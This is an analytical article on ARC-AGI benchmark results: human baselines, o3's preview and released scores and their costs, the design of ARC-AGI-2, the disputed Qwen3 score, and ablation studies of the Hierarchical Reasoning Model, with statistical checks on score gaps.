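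*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found both a public and a semi-private score in only 11 of 82 papers. On ARC-AGI-1, the average drop from public to semi-private scores was 10.8 points and the median was 6.1, but individual results ranged from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 37.8. That range is too wide to convert a public score into a hidden one by subtracting a standard amount. The survey also found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on at least 100. Small samples make scores noisier, but noise alone doesn't raise an average, so many of the small tests probably used easier tasks or were published because the result was good.

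### How well people do

Testing people on both the public and private sets could have helped show whether lower private scores came from harder tasks or from overfitting. The only human scores on the private set are 97% and 98%, from Chollet's two early testers. Two people are too few to represent the general population, and scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect a difference in difficulty.

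The public tasks have much better data. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a New York University study, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person usually received five random tasks from either the public training set or the public evaluation set, and about ten people tried each task. They had three attempts per task, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether it was correct. They received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus.

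The 64% average on the evaluation tasks was for three attempts, and the average on the training tasks was 76.2%. With two attempts, as on the leaderboard, people averaged 60.2% on the evaluation tasks, compared with 42% for Greenblatt's method. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation part dropped out before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They also note that higher pay for correct answers or a different group of people might change the result.

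LeGris and colleagues pooled the participants' results and compared them with those of Greenblatt's method at two attempts. They counted 225 tasks that only people had solved and 2 that only the machine had solved. This compares the best of about ten people on each task with a single system.

People's scores on the training and evaluation tasks differed by 12 points, so two sets with the same author and format can differ considerably in difficulty for people. A similar gap between the public and hidden evaluation tasks would explain a good part of icecuber's drop, but nobody had given the hidden tasks to a comparable group of people. Chollet and colleagues list this lack of data among the flaws of ARC-AGI-1 that they set out to fix in ARC-AGI-2.

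## December 2024 to spring 2025: o3 and the second version of the test

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation had already tested it on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and presented the results with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The previous best score on those tasks was the ARChitects' 56%, and GPT-4o had scored 5% that June.

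In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, and the foundation measured 41% and 53% on the same hidden tasks. This was a different model from the one the foundation had tested earlier, so these scores are not a failed re-run of the earlier result.

### Six tries or 1,024

OpenAI chose the two settings for the December test. o3 tried each puzzle 6 times in the cheaper setting and 1,024 times in the expensive one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who co-created ConceptARC, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that her understanding was that o3 submitted the most common answer among its samples. The same explanation appears as a rumour in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

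If that is right, o3 relied on voting as MindsAI had, and more samples made the vote more reliable. Suppose o3 solves a puzzle in 15% of its tries and gives many different wrong answers, each no more than 5% of the time. With 6 samples, there is a 38% chance that the right answer doesn't appear at all. With 1,024, the right answer appears about 154 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 51 times, so the right answer is practically certain to win the vote. But if two wrong answers are each more common than the right one, extra samples make failure more likely, even with two attempts.

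The amount of text o3 produced fits this account. On the 100 hidden tasks, it produced 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the cheaper setting and 5.7 billion in the expensive one, or about 56,000 per sample in both. The extra computing therefore went into more tries rather than longer ones. It raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling of computing. Greenblatt had gained about 3 points per doubling with GPT-4o, but he started from a lower score and had more of the easy tasks left to solve.

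OpenAI had published too little to settle what happened inside each sample. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges them. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could simply be one language model writing its answer from start to finish.

Mitchell at first called the result "brute-force compute" but withdrew the term because o3 doesn't try possibilities blindly. She still thought that making a thousand long attempts at each puzzle went against the spirit of a test for solvers that need little practice and little computing. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and argued that nobody could have got these results by spending more on GPT-4. But he said o3 was not yet artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

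### One run, three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so the foundation estimated what the test would have cost a customer. It later revised the estimate twice, changing only the assumed price per token.

The first estimate can be worked out from Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, who noted a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks with 6 samples each. That run produced 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million, the same as for o3's predecessor, o1. In March 2025 OpenAI began to sell o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, at $600 per million output tokens, as Willison (2025), in *OpenAI platform*, reported. The foundation decided that this was the better comparison. In December 2025 it switched to the $80 price of o3-pro. Multiplying the tokens by each price gives these costs per hidden task:

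| Estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

After the March revision, *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the cost of the expensive setting had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. The 75.7% score had qualified for the public leaderboard under the foundation's rules because the run cost less than $10,000. The same run cost about $20,100 at the March price, which is over that limit, and costs $2,680 at the latest price.

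ARC Prize's updated table uses different prices for the hidden and public tasks. It lists $26 per hidden task and $167 per public task, both at 6 samples per task. The public figure is higher mainly because it still uses the price of o1-pro, so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that the public tasks took six times as much work.

### The dispute over "tuned"

The foundation labelled the model "tuned" in its chart of the results. It explained that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks, and had given no further details. The foundation had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score was due to the training.

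Some readers felt misled. *o3 oh my*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects many of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the training, if it happened, raised serious questions about the announcement. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argues that other companies' models had not been trained on the tasks, so comparing their scores with o3's requires a caveat. It adds that people had to arrange the training for o3, and that a general intelligence would solve such puzzles without it.

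OpenAI staff disputed the impression that they had prepared o3 for the test. Rhythm Garg said the ARC-AGI tasks were a "tiny fraction" of the training data, that the company had done no further specialised training on the final version, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC-AGI when it trained o3. Brandon McKinzie said he had written a prompt that looked clean and used it. Greg Kamradt, who checked the results for the foundation, was surprised by how simple the prompt was.

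These accounts are compatible. "Tuned" suggests a special version of o3 for ARC-AGI, which Garg denied existed, but both sides agree that the 300 tasks were in the training data. It remains unknown how OpenAI used them. It may only have trained o3 on the text of the tasks and their solutions, or it may have used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning would probably have taught the model more.

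The rules allowed either, since the foundation publishes the training set so that developers can train on it. *ARC-AGI-2 + ARC Prize 2025 is Live!* (ARC Prize, 2025) compares the training tasks to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and the evaluation tasks to solving equations with them. Each hidden task has its own rule, so remembering the solutions to 300 other puzzles helps little directly. Contestants had trained their systems on far more tasks than o3 was trained on, in some cases hundreds of thousands of artificial ones. Mowshowitz thought that using 300 tasks and a plain prompt was, if anything, to o3's credit.

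The complaint about comparisons is reasonable, although "cheated" is the wrong word. Practice familiarizes a model with the format and the kind of rule Chollet likes to write, and his own definition counts that as experience. The jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% therefore reflects a better model, more computing and some deliberate practice, and no published test separates their effects.

The public scores can be used to check, in part, a more serious possibility, that o3 had memorised evaluation tasks. It scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks in the cheaper setting and 91.5% in the expensive one, which is 7.1 and 4 points more than on the hidden tasks. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and the public tasks are also easier. The scores therefore give no reason to suspect much memorisation, but they can't be used to tell how much o3 gained from the training tasks.

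In April 2025 the foundation wrote that the December model's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". It almost certainly meant the training set, which both its original note and Garg's statement specify. Taken literally, the later wording would mean that the model had trained on 750 of 1,000 tasks, at least 350 of them evaluation tasks.

### The o3 that people could buy

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model tested in December, which the foundation now calls o3-preview. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer for 7 of the 100 tasks, which counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

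At high effort, o3 failed to respond or ran out of time on 63 of the 100 tasks. It answered the other 37 and got 82% of those right. The foundation kept this result off the leaderboard because the tasks that came back first were easier, and models using less computing power also tended to fail the missing ones. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. Publishing only the 82% would have made the released o3 seem to match the preview.

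According to the foundation, OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, could process images as well as text, and had further training for chat and other products. It also said that the computing used for the preview was not available to customers, and that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI tasks. The foundation considered some indirect exposure likely because the tasks are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller.

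OpenAI described the change as an improvement for its customers. *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the released version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, and might show "disparities" on benchmarks as a result. Zhou still expected it to be a much better model for users, partly because they would wait less for an answer.

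The Decoder compares the preview's 76% with the released model's 41%, both at "low compute", but "low" meant 6 samples per task in December and a reasoning-effort setting in April. Even the cheaper December setting cost $27 per ARC-AGI-1 task at the latest estimate, while the released o3 at medium effort cost $2.52 per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The released model's lower score could come from its smaller size, lack of practice, smaller budget or training for chat, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

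The foundation ran both tests itself on the same hidden tasks and verified both scores. The April result is not a failure to reproduce the December score in the strict sense, because a strict re-run would have needed the December model with its December settings, and OpenAI never sold that model. The April result gives no reason to doubt that a system at OpenAI solved about three-quarters of the puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle.

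But people who remembered "o3 scored 87.5%" and paid for o3 in April did not get a model that could do this. Nor could they buy back the difference with more computing, since the company didn't offer the preview's settings at any price. OpenAI and the foundation could have prevented much of the confusion by giving the December model a separate name from the start. (The switch also complicated o3's reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.)

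In the foundation's defence, its December report stated the number of samples and tokens used and disclosed the training on public tasks, so a careful reader knew that the 87.5% came from extraordinary conditions. No reader could have known that the released product would be a different model. Verification showed that the claim was true of the system tested, but people also applied it to the released model because both were called "o3".

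### Harder puzzles in the same format

The foundation had launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three weeks before the release of o3. Work on it had begun in late 2021, long before any model came close to solving the first version. It keeps the coloured grids, the example pairs and the two attempts. The puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per task, and Chollet and colleagues designed many of them around combinations of rules:

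- Several rules apply at once. In one task, the solver has to cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured objects outside it and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
- A rule applies repeatedly, and each step depends on the last. The solver might place objects one after another, with the position of each determined by the one before, so nobody can place the fifth without first placing the other four.
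- The context changes the rule. Shapes may have to go in a stack at the left or right edge, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- Symbols get their meaning within the task. In one puzzle, small rectangles with holes serve as a key: a rectangle with two holes gives the colour for every larger shape that has two holes.

These features also make the tasks harder for programs like icecuber. With a library of 100 operations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible chains of ten dependent steps. A program with a loop could be much shorter, but the search has to find the right loop. When the rule depends on context, the search has to find a condition and two different procedures.

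The foundation also removed from the evaluation sets every task that a 2020 competition entry had solved. This worked against the old programs, and icecuber fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. But removing those tasks can't guarantee that the rest will resist a larger or cleverer search. ARC Prize says brute force would eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited time and money.

Reviewers compared the remaining tasks side by side to find near-duplicates. They treated two tasks as redundant if one program would probably solve both, and discussed each pair until the final sets had no overlaps. A duplicate shared between a public and a hidden set would let a developer prepare for the hidden task by solving the public one.

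### Four hundred people in a conference room

To get the human data that ARC-AGI-1 had lacked, the foundation invited members of the public to supervised sessions, most of them in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers. They received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each task they solved. In total, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the failures include tasks that people soon gave up on.

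The foundation then kept only tasks that people had solved. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people tried each task in the final evaluation sets, and at least two solved it. They found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, which supports the claim that the puzzles require no special training.

The launch post lists this as a human score of 100%, next to an average of 60%. The 100% is true by design, because the foundation dropped the tasks that would have lowered it. It means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. The 60% is the fairer comparison for a single AI system, although it depends on how attempts are counted. In the paper, 66% of attempts at individual test grids succeeded, and 75% when attempts were grouped by task.

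ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, gives typical times of 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The 300-second figure seems too high, because the average in the San Diego study was 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds.

The foundation used these results to match the three evaluation sets to within one percentage point. If five people try each task, the average for a set of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so two sets with the same measured average could still differ in true difficulty by a few points.

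The sets are matched on how hard people find them, but contamination could still make the public set easier for a language model. The foundation preferred to put newly written tasks in the hidden sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public.

### Cost as a second axis

With ARC-AGI-2, the foundation began to publish a cost per task beside every score. Its leaderboard became a chart of accuracy against cost, which helps separate systems that find a rule quickly from those that try a vast number of possibilities. The foundation chose money as the measure because it allows a direct comparison between machines and people.

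On such a chart, several systems can each be the best for their price. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* recommended o3 for the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost.

The o3 preview also shows the weakness of cost as a measure. Cost depends on what a company decides to charge, and for an unreleased model someone has to guess the price. The launch post lists the preview at 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $200 per task and the ARChitects at 53.5% for $0.25, which makes the preview 800 times as expensive. At the price the foundation adopted nine months later, it was a little over 100 times as expensive, although neither system had changed.

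The human cost per task is also uncertain. The foundation lists $17 because that is what the study cost per task, including payments to people for turning up, but it believes the true figure is between $2 and $5. A model that costs $10 per task is cheaper than people by the first figure and at least twice as expensive by the second. Cost is still better than no measure, and a hundredfold difference would remain large after most price changes, though smaller differences may disappear.

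### The first scores

Almost every system failed. Chollet and colleagues give these semi-private scores as of 14 May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects (2024) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| icecuber (2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low effort | 23.3% | 0.9% |
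| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The foundation's April report gives o3's score more exactly as 2.9% at medium effort and 1.9% at low effort. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 0%.

The order of the systems in the right-hand column means very little. A score of 3% is fewer than four tasks out of 120, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. o3-mini at high effort scored 0% at the launch in March and 3% by May. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful. One of their aims was to separate systems of different ability, which ARC-AGI-2 couldn't do at first. The foundation continued to use ARC-AGI-1 because it was more sensitive.

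The o3 preview's scores on the new version are only estimates. In December 2024, Chollet guessed that the new version might reduce its score to under 30%, even in the expensive setting. In March 2025, the foundation estimated about 4% with 6 samples per task and up to 15 or 20% with very high compute, based on puzzles it had carried over from the first version.

Chollet and colleagues attribute the low scores to models' difficulty with combining rules, using context and interpreting symbols. The launch post includes example tasks that no leading model had solved, and the foundation wrote new tasks with the known weaknesses of reasoning models in mind. A test built this way will produce low scores at first, but those scores don't show how long the weaknesses will last.

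The size of the grids may be another cause. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar took ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and duplicated every row and column. The rule stayed the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but a model had to read four times as many digits. o1-mini solved 80% fewer tasks, according to the summary Mowshowitz quotes. Bober-Irizar concluded that o3 was the first model to handle grids of the usual size reliably, and that this partly explained its high score in December.

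If so, part of the jump from o1 to o3 came from keeping better track of long inputs, and part of the fall on ARC-AGI-2 came from trouble keeping track of larger grids. The experiment used a small, older model, so it can't show how large either effect was for o3. But the foundation matched its sets by how hard people find them, and people barely notice grid size, so a low score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at combining rules.

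The scores soon became more informative. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% on the private set. Commercial models later scored far higher.

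## Summer 2025: the re-runs of Qwen3 and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In the summer of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation checked two nearly identical reported scores. Alibaba had reported 41.8% on ARC-AGI for a new version of its large language model Qwen3. Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, had reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1 for a very small experimental model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). In the re-runs, Qwen3 scored about 11% and HRM 32%. There is still no agreed explanation for the gap between Qwen3's reported and re-run scores. HRM kept most of its reported score, but the foundation's further experiments undermined the explanation that had made the model famous.

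### Qwen3's 41.8%

Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 on 21 July 2025. The model has 235 billion parameters, another word for weights, and uses 22 billion of them at a time. Anyone can download it. Unlike o3, it is a "non-thinking" model, which means that it doesn't produce a separate chain of reasoning before its answer. In the model card, the document that accompanies the download, Qwen compared it with its predecessor and four competitors:

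| Model | ARC-AGI score on the card |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, new version | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, non-thinking | 30.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% |
| Qwen3, previous version, non-thinking | 4.3% |

The new score was about the same as the 41% that the released o3 scored at low reasoning effort, and almost ten times the score of a predecessor released less than three months earlier. On the day of the release, the newsletter Interconnects called the model's results impressive and mentioned the ARC-AGI figure in particular. A jump of this size was not absurd, since on the same card the score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 37.7 to 95.0, and the score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 24.7 to 70.3.

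The card doesn't specify the ARC-AGI version, the task set, the prompt or the number of attempts. The decimals suggest a set of 400 tasks, where each task is worth a quarter of a percentage point and a rounded score has to end in .0, .3, .5 or .8. All six scores in the table do, which would happen about once in 250 cases if the last digits were random. The public training set and the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 have 400 tasks each, so Qwen probably used one of these, and 41.8% would be 167 solved tasks.

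Within two days Chollet objected in public. According to AI News' *a quiet day* (2025), a digest of social media posts, he wrote that his team could not reproduce the score on either the public or the semi-private evaluation set. He found the model's performance more in line with other recent base models, and advised people to rely only on scores that the foundation had verified. Greg Kamradt also asked publicly how to reproduce the result. (In one passage AI News attaches the claim to Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the same week, but the 41.8% belongs to the model described here.)

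A member of the Qwen team replied that the team had used a different method to read the model's answers, based on JSON (a common text format for structured data), and offered to share the details privately. The team apparently also posted test code on GitHub. A version of the Qwen repository's front page from 8 August 2025 or later still listed the full write-up of the model's results as "coming soon".

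Epoch AI's page of test results for the model, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)*, lists 11% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1% on ARC-AGI-2. The page doesn't name the tester, but the 11% is apparently the foundation's own result on the semi-private set. That score falls between the card's scores for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which fits Chollet's description.

### How much of a gap can be chance

Sampling error affects both scores in a comparison. Sometimes the two errors partly cancel out and sometimes they add up, so the standard error of a difference is larger than that of either score but smaller than their sum. For scores *p*₁ on *n*₁ tasks and *p*₂ on *n*₂ different tasks, it is:

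√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

HRM's 41% on the 400 public evaluation tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, and its 32% on 100 hidden tasks has one of 4.7 points. The difference of 9 points then has a standard error of 5.3. For Qwen3, the calculation assumes that the reported score comes from 400 tasks and the re-run from 100:

| | Qwen3 | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 41.8% | 41% |
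| Re-run on hidden tasks | 11% | 32% |
| Difference (points) | 30.8 | 9 |
| Standard error of the difference (points) | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Difference in standard errors | 7.7 | 1.7 |

If a system were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap of at least 1.7 standard errors, in either direction, about 9% of the time, so HRM's drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance would practically never produce Qwen's gap of 7.7 standard errors. Even with only 100 tasks, that gap would be more than 5 standard errors.

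The 95% confidence interval for HRM's drop runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 1, so the data fit a serious loss of accuracy about as well as they fit none. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't prove that HRM was equally good at both sets. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small hidden set, and testing HRM on more public tasks could not bring the standard error below 4.7 points. With 400 hidden tasks, the same 9-point drop would have been 2.7 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

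*PotARCin* gives such intervals for its own scores. For one of its exercises, a score of 50% from 100 attempts has a 95% interval of 40.4% to 59.6%. With 800 attempts, a score of 46.6% has an interval of 43.2% to 50.1%. These intervals are probably a little too narrow as predictions for new tasks, because each task is counted once in each of two runs, and a model that fails a task in one run is likely to fail it in the other.

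*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that many highly cited ARC results above 80% come from tests on fewer than 10 tasks. Even with 10 tasks, a system that solves 8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for its true success rate.

### What could explain Qwen3's gap

With chance ruled out, a different version of the model is the least likely remaining explanation, because Qwen published the weights under a dated name. A tester could have used Qwen's compressed copy, which has less precise weights, but this kind of compression should not lower a model's score by three-quarters.

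Different tasks could explain part of the gap. Qwen may have reported a score on the public training set, while the foundation tested the public evaluation set, which also has 400 tasks but is harder. The GPT-4o result is evidence against this. The card lists 8.8% for GPT-4o, close to the 9% the foundation measured on public tasks in June 2024, and GPT-4o would probably have scored higher on the easier training tasks. The match is not conclusive, because the card refers to a later version of GPT-4o.

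*Qwen3's Agentic Advance* notes that the team didn't disclose the updated training data, so contamination is hard to rule out in general. But a model that had simply memorised the public answers should also have done well when the foundation gave it the public tasks, and Chollet reported that it didn't. Contamination could explain the whole gap only if Qwen's prompt elicited the memorised answers and the foundation's prompt didn't.

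The answer format, which is the Qwen team's explanation, could have lowered the score in two ways. First, the foundation's software may have failed to recognise correct answers because they came in an unexpected form. To lower the score from 41.8% to 11%, the software would have had to reject almost three of every four correct grids, and anyone who looked through the model's output would probably have noticed.

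Format instructions could also change how the model works on a puzzle. A non-thinking model can still write out its steps as part of its answer, so it can examine the examples first if the prompt allows an explanation. If the answer must be only a grid, the model has to produce the first cell at once. This could matter a great deal for a model that tends to write at length. According to a post summarised by AI News, the new Qwen3 used over three times as many tokens as its predecessor in another organisation's tests, and more than Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking switched on. A low limit on answer length would also hurt such a model. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for most questions.

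The competitors' scores on the card limit how much a generous set-up can explain. If Qwen had counted a task as solved whenever one of many attempts succeeded, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 should have benefited too, but neither reached 10%. So either the set-up suited the new Qwen3 much better than it suited these models, or the team treated its own model differently, or the 41.8% contains an error. The published evidence doesn't show which, and it gives no grounds for accusing anyone of dishonesty.

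The Qwen3 case comes closer than any other on ARC-AGI to a failure to reproduce in the strict sense. Chollet's team had the same weights and tried both public and hidden tasks, and the gap is far too large to be chance. However, no outsider has published a test using Qwen's exact prompt, settings and answer-reading code. The re-runs show that 41.8% was a poor guide to how the model would do on new puzzles, but they don't settle whether it ever solved 167 public tasks on Alibaba's machines.

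Alibaba's models have since far exceeded the disputed figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Qwen3.8-27B, an August 2026 model with about a ninth as many parameters.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

HRM has 27 million parameters, so the Qwen3 model is almost 9,000 times as large. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient published the HRM paper in June 2025. They described the design as inspired by the human brain, which processes information at several levels and speeds. They reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, discussions of the paper on X drew over 4 million views.

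The method has these steps:

1. The software makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping colours. Researchers call this augmentation. The alterations apply to inputs and outputs alike, so every copy is a valid puzzle.
2. It splits each copy into single pairs of input and output grids, and labels the pairs with an ID that stands for the task and the alteration.
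3. HRM receives one input grid and its ID, and has to predict the output grid. It doesn't see the task's other examples at this point. The ID selects a list of numbers, an "embedding", which training adjusts until it leads the model to apply the right rule.
4. Inside HRM, two modules work in alternation on a shared internal state. Module H changes slowly and is meant to plan, while module L changes quickly and is meant to work out details.
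5. After each round, HRM produces a complete output grid and a score for whether to stop. If the score favours continuing, the unfinished prediction goes through the modules again. This repetition is the "outer loop".
6. For the test grid, HRM predicts an output for every altered copy, and the software holds a vote, as MindsAI's did.

Suppose a task's rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, and its ID is 17. During training, HRM receives each example's input with the number 17, and its weights change until it produces the mirrored grid. After training, HRM receives the test input with the number 17 and should mirror that too. A person infers the rule from the examples, but HRM has to store it in its weights beforehand. It can't attempt a puzzle whose ID was absent from its training.

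### The verified scores

Besides its $10,000 cost limit, the foundation requires a system like HRM to be open source and to finish within 12 hours. Because HRM has to train on the examples of every puzzle it will face, training and testing happened in a single run. On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the run took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, or about $1.50 per task.

The foundation called the resulting 32% an approximate reproduction and an impressive score for such a small model, though not a record; the ARChitects had reached 56% on the same tasks in 2024. The foundation described the 9-point drop from the public score as on the high side of normal variation, and noted that nobody had matched the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 for difficulty. It argued that severe overfitting to the public tasks could have reduced the score to 10% or less.

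A collapse in HRM's score would have been clear evidence of overfitting, but the lack of one doesn't rule out a milder form. Wang and colleagues could have chosen settings that happened to suit the public tasks, which would lower the model's score on new ones by a few points. HRM's design protects it from the simplest kind of overfitting, since the model trains afresh on the examples of whatever tasks it has to solve.

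HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $201. The run went 35 minutes over the time limit because the foundation had chosen to save extra copies of the model during it, and the foundation accepted the result anyway. A score of 2% is two or three tasks out of 120, about as many as icecuber solved. It is well below the 5% at which Chollet and colleagues begin to take scores seriously, and the foundation did not consider it meaningful progress.

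### Replacing the brain-inspired part

The foundation then asked which parts of HRM produced its score. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, led a series of ablations, experiments that remove or change only one component of a system. Removing an essential component should make the score fall sharply.

Schürholt replaced the two modules with a transformer, the standard design behind modern language models, and kept the number of parameters and all the other steps the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two scored about the same. HRM outscored the transformer with more passes, but its lead shrank as the number of passes grew further.

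The hierarchy may still contribute something, since results got worse when modules H and L took either more or fewer steps than the original two each. But HRM also does more computation than a transformer of the same size, which could account for part of its lead, and a 5-point difference on 400 tasks is not much larger than its sampling error. The hierarchy, which received most of the publicity, can therefore explain at most a small share of the 41% score.

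### The outer loop

The number of passes through the outer loop made a much larger difference. A model with two passes, meaning one round of refinement, scored 13 points higher than one with a single pass. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score on the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize noted that Sapient had written relatively little about the outer loop in its paper.

Most of the benefit of HRM's loop came from using it in training. Schürholt trained one model with up to 16 passes per puzzle, then allowed it only one pass in the test. It scored over 15 points more than a model limited to one pass in both training and the test. Allowing more passes in the test helped less. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that each extra pass in training gives another chance to correct the model on the same puzzle, so it learns to make a better first prediction.

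The learned decision about when to stop had little effect on scores. A model that always ran 16 passes scored within a few points of one that could stop early. Stopping early did save computation, because the model used fewer passes per task.

This kind of loop wasn't new either. ARC Prize points to the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also feeds its output back through the same network repeatedly and computes when to stop.

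### Learning from other tasks

Wang and colleagues had trained HRM on examples from 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC, and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which they then tested it. The training data included the evaluation tasks' example pairs, which every solver is allowed to study, but not the test outputs.

Schürholt trained a model on the evaluation tasks alone, without the other 560 tasks, and it scored 31% with two attempts per task, compared with the original 41%. If HRM had learned general skills from those 560 tasks, removing them should have lowered its score much more. About three-quarters of the original score therefore came from fitting the model to the particular puzzles it would face.

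ARC Prize calls the remaining loss relatively small. By the formula above, 10 points between two scores on 400 tasks is about 3 standard errors, so the other tasks almost certainly helped. The 9-point drop on hidden tasks is nearly as large but much weaker evidence, because it depends on a set of only 100. (The formula leaves out the luck involved in training, since two models trained in the same way can also end up with somewhat different scores.)

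Even the model that scored 31% could use what it learned from one evaluation task to solve another. A stricter experiment would train a separate model for each task, using only altered copies of that task. The foundation didn't have time to run this experiment, but it expected a score close to the 21% that Liao and Gu had reported in *ARC-AGI without pretraining* for their method, which trains a new network from scratch on each task.

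ARC Prize therefore classed HRM as a form of test-time training, the technique that MindsAI and the ARChitects had used. Unlike their systems, HRM does not start from a pretrained language model. Training on a puzzle's examples produces weights that act as a program for applying its rule, but nobody can read that program. ARC Prize suspects that rules in this form will not generalise.

This makes HRM hard to judge by Chollet's definition of intelligence. A system that starts with almost no knowledge and trains on fewer than a thousand small puzzles should get more credit for 32% than a language model that has read much of the internet. But HRM trains on huge numbers of altered copies of those puzzles, and the formula counts information again each time a system fails to absorb it. The alterations also encode the developers' knowledge that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still valid. Nobody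 can calculate how these factors balance, but the ablations show that a brain-like design isn't the main reason for the score.

### How many copies are enough

The last group of ablations varied the number of altered copies per task. HRM scored much lower without any, but 300 copies gave almost the same result as the 1,000 in the paper, and even 30 came within 4% of the best score.

The copies are used both in training and in voting on answers at test time, and their use in training turned out to matter more. A model trained on many copies scored only slightly lower when fewer were used in the vote. Voting had helped MindsAI's model more than it helped HRM, possibly because HRM has already trained on every version used in the vote, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

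### The authors' reply and the smaller successor

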